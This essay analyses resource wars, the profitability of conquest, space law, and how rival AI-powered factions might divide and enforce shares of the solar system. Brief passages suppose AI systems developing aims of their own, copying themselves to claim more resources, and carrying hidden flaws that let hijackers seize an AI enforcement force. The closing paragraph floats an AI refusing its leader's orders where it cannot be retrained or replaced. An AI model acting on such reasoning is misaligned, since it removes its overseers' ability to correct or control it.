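*The geography of interstate resource wars* (Caselli, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) found that countries clash more often when oil lies close to a border. This is what we would expect if countries fight over oil, because an army that has to advance farther to seize an oilfield has longer supply lines and gives the defender more chances to stop it.

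The working paper behind the article, *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars* (2013), covers 606 pairs of countries that share a border or have at most 400 miles of water between them. It counts a year as hostile if either country used force against the other, whether in a war, a raid or a blockade. It compares each country's relations with its different neighbours, so that a country that fights everybody does not distort the results. The table gives the paper's estimates, with distances in kilometres calculated from its formula.

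| Where the oil is | Chance of hostility in a given year |
|---|---|
| Neither country has any | 3.1% |
| One country has oil, right at the border | 11.6% |
| One country has oil, 100 km from the border | 5.8% |
| Both have oil, one at the border and one far away | 8.6% |
| Both have oil, about 70 km from the border | 4.1% |

Full-scale wars were much rarer. The average pair of countries was at war in 0.4 percent of years, compared with 2.6 percent for a pair in which only one country had oil and the oil was right at the border.

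The pattern also held where the border was older than the discovery of oil, so past wars that drew borders around oilfields can't fully explain it. But too few countries found oil during the period to show whether the same two neighbours became more hostile after a discovery. When Caselli and colleagues compared each pair of neighbours only with itself over time, most of the effects were no longer statistically significant.

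Their theory also predicts that two countries with equally exposed oil should fight less, because each could lose as much as it gained. The evidence for this is weak, because the risk of conflict depended almost entirely on how close the nearest oilfield was to the border. Two countries that both had oil right at the border would be about as likely to clash as if one of the fields were far away.

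This is discouraging for factions that might share a planet such as Mercury. A country can feel fairly safe about oil 300 kilometres inside its territory, but every mine on Mercury would in effect be close to the border, because a weapon in low orbit could reach the opposite side of the planet in about 45 minutes.

### Wars mainly for oil

In *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), Meierding argues that countries do not start major wars to obtain oil. She examined 180 conflicts between 1912 and 2010 in territory where oil had been found or was hoped for. Oil was barely a motive in more than 85 percent of them, according to a reviewer in *Roundtable 13-4* (Karam, Ashford and colleagues, 2021), a published debate about the book. Meierding includes the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s among these. In most of the other cases, oil led only to minor clashes or became a target in a war that had begun for other reasons,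 as when Japan invaded the Dutch East Indies during the Second World War.

She gives four reasons why oil wars are rare. An invasion can wreck the wells, and local people can sabotage an occupier's pipelines. Other countries may respond with sanctions or troops, and oil companies hesitate to invest billions where they can't tell who will be in charge in ten years.

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 is the one possible exception. Iraq was in an economic crisis, and Saddam Hussein wanted Kuwait's oil to relieve it. Meierding uses Iraqi government archives to argue that Saddam's main motive was fear. He believed that the United States was trying to overthrow him, partly by manipulating oil prices, and came to see seizing Kuwait as his only way out. He lost Kuwait but stayed in power, and thought he had won. A faction with plenty of energy could likewise seize more because it feared a rival.

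Two of the reviewers, Emma Ashford and Jeff Colgan, think Meierding's definition of oil wars wrongly excludes some. Colgan points out that Japan's campaign for oil brought it into war with new enemies, including the United States. Meierding replies that Japan was already at war, and that preventing wars requires knowing why countries start them. This distinction is reasonable for a historian, but it would matter little to a lagging country whether an advanced faction started a war by seizing its mines or seized them during a war already under way.

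Ashford suggests from the same cases that if countries seize oil mostly during wars, it may be because they can no longer rely on buying it. Advanced factions could face the same problem even in peacetime if they stopped trading with each other, as Davidson thinks a leading country might.

In January 2026 American special forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The Trump administration then said it would control Venezuelan oil sales indefinitely (Hill, Iversen and Hart, 2026, *Oil, Power, and the Climate Stakes of the U.S. Move in Venezuela*). In *Explaining Trump's Oil Grab*, Meierding (2026) acknowledges that this may be an exception to her theory but notes that the administration also had other aims.

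Meierding explains how the United States avoided all but one of the usual problems. The raid did not damage the oil industry, American forces stayed offshore, and no country that objected was both able and willing to impose a serious penalty. But restoring Venezuela's output from less than 1 million barrels a day to the 3 million it once produced would cost about $100 billion over ten years, and American oil companies were reluctant to pay for it. An advanced faction with its own robots could avoid this problem too, because it would not have to persuade any oil company.

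### Scarcity, windfalls and civil war

Economists have found clearer links between resources and wars within countries. Caselli and colleagues summarise research finding that ethnic groups with more oil in their homelands are more likely to become victims of violence, and that groups are more likely to fight each other when one group's homeland holds most of the country's resources.

Poverty can also lead to violence. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004) used changes in rainfall to study 41 African countries. They estimated that when economic growth fell by five percentage points, the likelihood of civil conflict the following year rose by about half. Other economists have since questioned how robust that result is.

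Dube and Vargas (2013) found evidence that both resource wealth and low pay led to violence in Colombia. Violence increased in oil-producing areas when the price of oil rose, because there was more money to fight over. In coffee-growing areas, it increased when the price of coffee fell. Growing coffee takes many workers, so lower prices meant lower pay, and people gave up less by joining an armed group.

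If AI cut wages and raised the price of ore, miners in a lagging country could lose their pay just as the mine became more valuable to whoever controlled it. Better surveillance might help a government prevent an uprising, as Carvalho fears, but it would not stop soldiers from fighting each other over the mine.

### Whether conquest pays

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman studied five occupations, including Nazi rule in Western Europe, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe, and concluded that ruthless occupiers can suppress resistance and extract a great deal from modern industrial countries. Many political scientists have assumed that nobody can profit from such conquests because the people will strike, sabotage factories and fight back. Liberman asked only whether an industrial country is worth having once it has been taken, so he left out the cost of the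 fighting and any retaliation by other countries.

France is his strongest case. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) reports what France paid Germany.

| Year | Payments as a share of French GDP |
|---|---|
| 1940 (part of the year) | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part of the year) | 27.9% |

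Germany got most of this without seizing it by force. It charged France 400 million francs a day for the occupation, far more than the occupation cost, and spent the surplus on French goods. It also set an exchange rate that made those goods very cheap for Germans. The French government raised the money, about a third each from taxes, borrowing and printing francs. By one estimate that Occhino and colleagues cite, occupied countries supplied Germany with revenue equal to 40 percent of its own taxes. France supplied 42 percent of that revenue, which was worth about 17 percent of Germany's own taxes.

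However, the occupation of France lasted only four years, so it doesn't show how much a conqueror could extract over decades. The French economy shrank rapidly under the burden. We also can't learn much from this case about countries that resist more strongly. Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, points out that Liberman studied only countries that had been successfully conquered and exploited. Whatever made France easy to defeat may also have made it easy to occupy. Britain would probably have been harder to defeat and harder to occupy.

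Brooks also doubts that the Soviet empire, the only one of Liberman's cases from after the Second World War, made a profit. One study estimated that the empire cost the Soviet Union as much as 3 percent of its national output in 1980, and a 1988 report to the Soviet premier put subsidies to Eastern Europe at $17 billion a year.

Brooks argues that changes in the most advanced economies since then have made conquest less rewarding. Companies spread production over many countries, form alliances with foreign firms and can easily invest elsewhere, and more of what they produce depends on knowledge. An invader that captured a chip design company's offices would get the desks and computers, but the engineers could flee, work slowly or keep their best ideas to themselves. A captured factory might stop for lack of a part made abroad. Brooks does not think any one of these changes is decisive. He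 applies the argument only to highly advanced countries, and the changes he describes do little to protect a country whose wealth is copper ore.

### Seizing automated industry

Automation could remove much of the protection that Brooks describes. Robots don't strike or flee, and an automated mine would produce as much for an invader as for its owner, provided the invader could operate the mine's software or brought its own robots.

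Factories would be easier to make useless to an invader than mines. Their owners could delete the software or shut down the machines from another country, but the ore in a mine would remain. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced chip-making machines in Taiwan if China invaded. An invader might still want the building and the metal, but it would have to replace the system that made them productive.

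Rapid growth would also make captured factories less valuable, because the conqueror could soon build as many itself. The table shows how long that would take at different growth rates.

| Size of the captured industry, compared with the conqueror's own | At 3% a year | Doubling yearly | Doubling monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 years | 50 days | 4 days |
| 50% | 14 years | 7 months | 18 days |
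| 100% | 23 years | 1 year | 1 month |

If industry doubled every month, a war that delayed the conqueror's growth by a week would leave it with less industry than if it had not fought, even if it captured a tenth as much as it already had. It might still fight to stop a rival from growing, or to take things it could not build, such as land, ore and the best orbits.

Better technology lets an attacker win with fewer people and machines, but it also raises what those people and machines could produce at home instead. Since at least 1950, most investment in innovation has gone into civilian technology, which has made conquest less attractive to rich countries. If AI improved weapons much faster than civilian technology, conquest could become attractive again.

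Robots could also make a war easier to start. Brooks lists several reasons why advanced countries have had more to lose from war since 1945, including more destructive weapons, lost trade and voters who oppose it. Voters might object less if only machines fought on their side. But robot soldiers would not protect cities from nuclear weapons, so they would make the most difference in wars against countries that can't strike back.

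### Deudney's case against settling space

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling the solar system would make large-scale war more likely and could endanger everyone on Earth. He starts with the ballistic missile, which he considers the most important space technology so far. It travels through space and can destroy a city on another continent about half an hour after launch.

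Deudney expects settlements on Mars and the asteroids to add to this danger. Settlers would live very differently from people on Earth and might eventually evolve into separate species. They would probably want independence, and distance would make them hard to govern. But settlers and people on Earth could do each other enormous harm, because anyone who can move an asteroid to mine it can also aim it at a planet. Deudney therefore wants governments to put off settlement and use space mainly to monitor Earth and support arms control.

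An asteroid would make a powerful weapon. A rocky one 100 metres wide, hitting Earth at 20 kilometres a second, would release about 60 megatons of energy, more than any nuclear bomb ever tested. An attacker who started early would need to give it only a small push. Changing an asteroid's speed by 2 centimetres a second moves it about 6,300 kilometres off course in ten years, roughly the radius of Earth.

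But a defender could make the asteroid miss with an equally small push ten years ahead, which is easier than the attacker's task of hitting a moving planet. With only a month's warning, the defender would have to change the asteroid's speed by about 2.4 metres a second, or 120 times as much. So a faction that watched the sky closely would have a good chance of stopping such an attack, and advanced factions would probably have faster weapons anyway.

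Advocates of settlement reject Deudney's broader argument too. Robert Zubrin, the founder of the Mars Society, argues in *The Case for Space* (2019) that countries go to war because they wrongly believe resources are limited. Nazi Germany fought for more living space, but Germans today are far richer on less land. Zubrin thinks settling space would make that mistake harder to repeat.

This is a good argument against fighting for a higher standard of living, but it does not cover wars fought out of fear. Saddam Hussein was trying to save his government, and in Powell's theory a larger future prize can make war more likely. New wealth also does not reliably bring peace. Caselli and colleagues found more conflict between countries when one had oil near the border than when neither had any.

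The philosopher Émile Torres similarly warns that distant settlements would be in constant conflict. In reply, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2019) finds this unpersuasive and worries that taking it too seriously would delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. Many advocates of space settlement add that a self-sufficient colony could survive a disaster on Earth. That would be valuable, but such a colony would also have less to lose by attacking Earth.

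Deudney's argument changes if machines settle space instead of people. Obedient AI running factories there would not seek independence or evolve into another species, so a government might control it for longer than it could control human settlers. If the AI developed aims of its own, Deudney's worry would apply again. The danger could also come much sooner, because industry that doubled every month could spread through the solar system before governments had agreed on any rules.

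Space also lacks the settled ownership that helps protect oilfields on Earth. When Iraq invaded Kuwait, almost every government agreed that the oil belonged to Kuwait, which made it easier to assemble a coalition to drive Iraq out. If two factions claimed the same part of Mercury, other governments might not agree on which was the aggressor.

European empires often confronted each other in inhabited places that neither controlled. In 1754 Virginian militia and French troops clashed over the upper Ohio valley, and the fighting grew into the Seven Years' War. In 1898 British and French expeditions met at Fashoda on the upper Nile, and France withdrew after several weeks. Britain had far more troops nearby and a stronger navy, so the French could see that they would lose a war. Factions whose industry doubled every month might find it much harder to tell who was stronger.

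## Agreements to divide the solar system

Two factions that can't tell which is stronger might still agree in advance how to share the solar system. Other governments would then know whose claim to defend, as they did when Iraq invaded Kuwait. Current space law is little help, because it bans countries from owning any part of space but does not limit how much of it they may use.

### Present space law

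The main agreement is the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1967), better known as the Outer Space Treaty, which 109 countries had joined by 2020. Article II bars countries from appropriating outer space or any celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or "by any other means". Article I lets every country use space freely, but only for the benefit of all countries, however poor. Governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, and whoever puts equipment there still owns it.

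Lawyers disagree about whether a company that mines ore in space has appropriated anything. Since 2015, American law, now in *National and Commercial Space Programs* in the US Code, has entitled citizens to own, use and sell any space resource they have "obtained", subject to the country's international obligations. People who defend this position often compare mining to fishing, since fishermen own their catch without owning the sea. An article in The Space Review objects that the treaty makes governments responsible for their companies, so a ban on appropriation by a space agency must also cover a mining firm. The fishing comparison is more convincing for a few tonnes of ore than for Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, which would use up half of Mercury.

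Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed similar laws, according to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*. The Moon Agreement of 1979 had stricter rules on natural resources, but none of the biggest space powers joined. In 2020 President Trump ordered American diplomats to oppose attempts to treat it as binding on everyone, and declared that the United States does not view space as a "global commons". Later that year, the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles for exploring space. Signatories affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation, and they may set up "safety zones" around their operations, where others are expected to coordinate with them. More than 40 countries have signed. China and Russia have a rival lunar programme with its own rules.

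A United Nations working group is trying to agree on non-binding principles for space resources. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) describes a draft that the group's chair published in September 2026, with six meetings planned before the next formal session in April 2027. *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (Space Renaissance International, 2025) shows that a year earlier the group had no "common understanding" on whether to include the Accords' sentence about extraction. A binding treaty is further off. The American delegation said in 2026 that no more treaties were needed, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*.

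None of these texts settles whether one faction may put collectors around most of the Sun. The faction would own its collectors without having to claim any territory, and it could argue that it was only using space freely, as Article I allows. Its rivals could reply that using nearly all the sunlight amounts to appropriation "by means of use". The American law doesn't resolve the dispute, because it covers only resources already obtained. If the collectors shaded another country's, the treaty would oblige the builder to consult that country but not to stop.

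A country can also leave the treaty by giving a year's notice. If its industry doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold during that year. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* predicts that the rule in practice will be "seizers keepers", meaning whoever takes a resource first keeps it.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Rivals have most to gain from a deal while each of them could still lose everything. Suppose two factions have even chances of winning 10²⁶ watts, about a quarter of the Sun's output, and the loser will be left with 10¹³ watts, about half of what people use today. They could agree to take half of the prize each. If a faction values energy by its logarithm, so that every tenfold increase is worth the same to it, the two options compare as follows:

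*Sure half: log₁₀(5 × 10²⁵) = 25.7*

*Even chance: ½ × 26 + ½ × 13 = 19.5*

This faction values the sure half far more than the gamble. It would even prefer a guaranteed three-millionth of the prize to the gamble, because 10¹⁹·⁵ watts is about one three-millionth of 10²⁶. A faction that valued every watt equally would be indifferent between the sure half and the gamble.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) calculates how such a deal changes as one side becomes more likely to win. In its example, the United States and China each have utility equal to the logarithm of the resources they get. Without a deal, the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. A side whose chance of winning is *p* will therefore accept any guarantee of more than 10⁴ᵖ units. The table gives these minimum shares and what remains for the two sides to bargain over.

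| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the follower would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 90% | 40% | 0.03% | 60% |
| 95% | 63% | 0.02% | 37% |
| 99% | 91% | 0.01% | 9% |

An equal split is better for both sides than the gamble as long as neither side's chance of winning is above about 92 percent. They could therefore agree to split equally despite considerable overconfidence, even if each put its own chance of winning at 90 percent.

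Waiting for more information makes the gains smaller on average. Suppose the leader's chance is 90 percent today, and next month's news is equally likely to move it to 81 or 99 percent. The amount left to bargain over would then be 83 or 9 percent of the total, respectively, averaging 46 percent, compared with 60 percent today. The leader may still want to hold out for better terms, but the follower can offer it a larger share to settle now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same point with the simpler example of a country that prefers a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of getting all of them.

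The result depends on how the factions value resources. Suppose one values every unit equally, while the other has logarithmic utility, meaning it values each doubling of its share equally. If each is equally likely to win a fight, both would prefer any deal that gives the first faction between 50 and 99 percent. The first can hold out for nearly everything because the second is so afraid of losing. If both value every unit equally, they gain from sharing only by avoiding the damage of a fight. Most governments are probably closer to the logarithmic case, but a small group that had seized power for the sake of an ideology might not be.

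### The case for waiting

An early deal might divide almost everything people will ever have, and the people signing it might understand very little of what they were dividing. Forethought compares this concern to the one behind rules that stop children from marrying or taking on debt. The worry is that wiser people would have seen from the start that the deal was a mistake. A deal that was reasonable when signed can still turn out badly for one side, as any insurance policy can. Leaders may also not trust or understand the AI systems advising them.

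*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore suggests putting off some of the decisions. Countries could ban the ownership or use of resources in space for a time, or require UN approval for each claim. They could also agree that no one may send missions beyond the solar system without broad international consensus. Some limits could take effect only when needed, for example once the space economy reached 1 percent of Earth's. Governments might easily accept such limits today, while that point seems remote.

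That trigger might leave very little time. If industry in space doubled every month and Earth's economy didn't grow, the space economy would go from 1 percent of the size of Earth's to equal size in less than seven months. The countries would need to agree on the next step beforehand.

Temporary agreements can at least be easier to sign than permanent ones. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States. After five years, its members began negotiating permanent agreements, which took effect four years later. But if industry doubled every month, those four years would be long enough for its energy use to grow from today's level to the Sun's whole output. A fixed end date may also lead both sides to race for power, since whoever is stronger when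 the agreement expires will get better terms.

A moratorium on claims also needs enforcement, so waiting does not avoid the problem of trust. A reasonable compromise might be to settle the shares early and leave open what people may do with them. The factions could also leave part of the solar system unallocated, in case they later recognise overlooked claims, such as those of future generations or of AI systems that turn out to deserve rights.

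### Keeping each side to its share

A treaty to divide the solar system, meant to prevent war, can break down once one side is sure it could take everything. This is the same commitment problem that can start a war. There are four main ways to make the treaty hold, and each fails under different conditions.

The first is detecting violations. The United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with their nuclear arms treaties using satellites and, later, inspectors. Telescopes could detect a large swarm of collectors by its waste heat, but they couldn't be used to count self-copying machines stored inside a mine. The Outer Space Treaty lets countries visit one another's stations on celestial bodies after giving notice, but this right doesn't cover collectors in open space. Spacecraft have so far taken years to get into orbit around Mercury, so inspectors would have to be stationed there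 permanently.

Detection must also be fast. Suppose two equal factions have promised to stop growing for a while, and one secretly lets its industry double every month. After a week, that faction would have 54 percent of their combined industry, and its rival could still respond. After three months it would have 89 percent, and discovering the violation might no longer help the rival.

A second method is to release claims in stages. Both sides would grow in proportion, and neither would start on the next group of asteroids until it had checked that the other had kept to the last agreement. A small violation would bring a small punishment, such as a delay. Forethought notes that this works only if each side can see what the other has, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. The second condition would fail if somebody invented a weapon that could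 disable a rival's forces in one attack. Threatening to withhold the next stage also becomes less effective towards the end, when little is left to release.

The factions could also deliberately stay vulnerable to each other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, so that each knew it would be destroyed in return if it launched a nuclear attack. Factions in space might likewise agree to leave their collectors unarmoured, or to keep mirrors that could burn the other side's collectors. Each could put an AI system in charge of retaliation, instructed to answer small violations with small responses. This arrangement breaks down if one side hides a reserve large enough to survive an exchange of attacks, and a false alarm could destroy the industry of both. It also doesn't protect anyone who can't retaliate.

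Finally, the rivals could build a third party to enforce the treaty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls such systems "treaty bots", and Forethought imagines an impartial military force run by AI that both sides had designed. The force could be weaker than either side and still enforce the treaty. If military strength simply adds up, and one side has 60 units and the other 40, a force of just over 20 could join the weaker side and outmatch the stronger. But if the balance shifted to 90 and 10, the force would need more than 80, so it would have to grow as the leader pulled ahead. It would also be an extremely valuable target for hijacking, because whoever planted a hidden flaw in its software could use it to take everything.

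A gentler option is for rivals to merge gradually. Members of the European Union gave up separate trade policies and, in many cases, separate currencies, partly to make war between them harder to imagine. Rivals could similarly develop their most advanced AI together so that neither had a lead to exploit, but they would have to start while they still needed each other.

Forethought is unsure whether such a deal is possible but is more hopeful than not. It expects the methods to work better together, and suspects that leaders may find the most promising ones too strange to rely on. Staged claims seem the best place to start because they require the least trust, but they only work if growth is slow enough for inspectors to keep up. The factions might therefore first have to agree on a limit to how fast they grow.

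### Shares for lagging populations

Two leading factions could solve all of these problems and still leave everyone else with nothing. When European governments met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 to set rules for claiming territory in Africa, partly to avoid fighting each other, no African government was represented.

A lagging country's share would depend on the rule for dividing the Sun's output. Bangladesh, for example, has about 2 percent of the world's people but only 0.4 percent of its economic output, so it would receive more if shares followed population than if they followed economic output. The table compares three rules. The last represents a division by power, in which the leading countries keep almost everything and give a billionth of the Sun's output to the seven billion people who live elsewhere.

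| Rule | Bangladesh's share of the Sun's output | Power per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every person | 2% | 47 million gigawatts |
| In proportion to present economic output | 0.4% | 9 million gigawatts |
| A billionth for everyone outside the leading factions | Less than a ten-billionth | 55 megawatts |
| Today's world average, for comparison | | 2.3 kilowatts |

Even the least generous rule for dividing the Sun's energy would give people more than 20,000 times the energy they use now, so larger shares matter mainly for security and influence. A country with 2 percent of the Sun's output could defend itself and help decide what happens to other stars, but a country that depended on donated energy could not.

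An agreement to divide the solar system equally would have to specify who receives a share. Forethought describes a scheme in which every citizen receives "star credits", tradeable claims to a fraction of the stars that a government controls. But the citizens in its example are all American, and a lagging population would benefit only if the scheme covered the whole world. AI systems could also receive shares if they had the same rights as people. Eight trillion of them would reduce humanity's share to about a thousandth, and they could copy themselves to get more. A treaty could avoid this by fixing the list of human shares on the day it took effect.

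A division by wealth would probably be an auction, like government sales of radio frequencies. The date would matter, since an AI boom that raised the leading country's share of world output from 25 to 90 percent would cut all other countries' combined share of bidding power from 75 to 10 percent. A lagging country should therefore want an early auction, or a rule that bases bidding power on incomes from before the boom.

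People may also sell their shares too cheaply. In the 1990s the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for state property. Most were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, and they quickly sold the vouchers for very little. A small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests letting people trade away only a limited part of their future claims, perhaps 10 percent.

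A trust could hold a population's share permanently, lease it to companies that have the robots to use it, and pay the rent to that population. Tonga did something similar in Earth orbit around 1990. It had no satellites, but it registered several valuable orbital positions under the international rules and leased them to foreign operators. This worked because the operators needed a registered position to avoid interference. But a company controlled by a Tongan princess managed the leases and kept part of the income, so a trust's rent would need the same safeguards as any other resource income.

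An agreement could also reserve zones for poorer countries. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company from a rich country that wants to mine the deep seabed can be required to propose two sites of equal estimated value. The International Seabed Authority picks one to set aside for developing countries. The company knows the most about the ore, but it has no reason to hide the better site because it doesn't know which one it will get. The same method could divide asteroids fairly, but it would not stop a country that refused to take part. The United States never joined the convention, and in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law.

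Sunlight needs a different rule, because a zone far from the Sun is worthless for solar power if others have filled the orbits closer in with collectors. A treaty would have to guarantee an amount of energy rather than a region of space. The owners of the inner collectors would have to leave gaps between them or send power outwards, and they could stop doing so at any time.

### Bargaining while the outcome is open

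Lagging countries can get the best terms while the leaders still need help to win, because their help is worth nothing to a leader that has already won. In Forethought's example, a faction with even odds can recruit an ally that would raise its chance of victory to 60 percent. The faction would be willing to promise that ally up to 78 percent of its winnings if it values resources by their logarithm, and up to 17 percent if it values every unit equally.

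Few countries can offer that much. Forethought names Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, whose chip factories and equipment leading AI companies can't quickly replace. It suggests that allied democracies build more of both to strengthen their position. A country without such industries might have ore, data centre sites or a vote at the United Nations. It would do better to offer these as part of a group, since a leader can easily replace one small supplier.

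The UN talks are one place to begin, but lagging countries do not have much influence there yet. The Secure World Foundation reports that in February 2026 the United States rejected the term "developing countries" in the space committee's documents and preferred "countries in special situations". China and several other delegations insisted on keeping the old term. Because the leaders disagree even on this term, they are unlikely to agree soon on what share of the Sun these countries should get.

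A faction that promised sunlight to other countries to win them as allies could break its promise after winning. Payment in advance is safer, so a country with something to offer could ask for robots, power plants and company shares now instead of sunlight later. These would make it richer and perhaps harder to attack, although nothing it owned would be safe from a faction that could defeat everyone else.

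If two or more leaders remained, they could put every country's share under the same enforcement system as their own. Seizing Bangladesh's share, for example, would then count as a breach of the whole treaty, and the other leaders would have reason to respond because whoever took the share would become stronger. But the leaders might agree to split it among themselves, as European powers divided much of Africa. To prevent this, they would have to design the system so that no share could be reassigned without its owner's consent, and do so while they still wanted those countries' support.

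If only one leader remained, the promise would depend on the AI systems that carried out its orders, or on its own willingness to keep it. An AI designed to honour the treaty might refuse to help break it, provided the leader could not retrain or replace it. The smaller the promised share, the less the leader would gain by breaking the treaty, and even a slight wish to keep its word might lead it to give up a billionth of the Sun's output.
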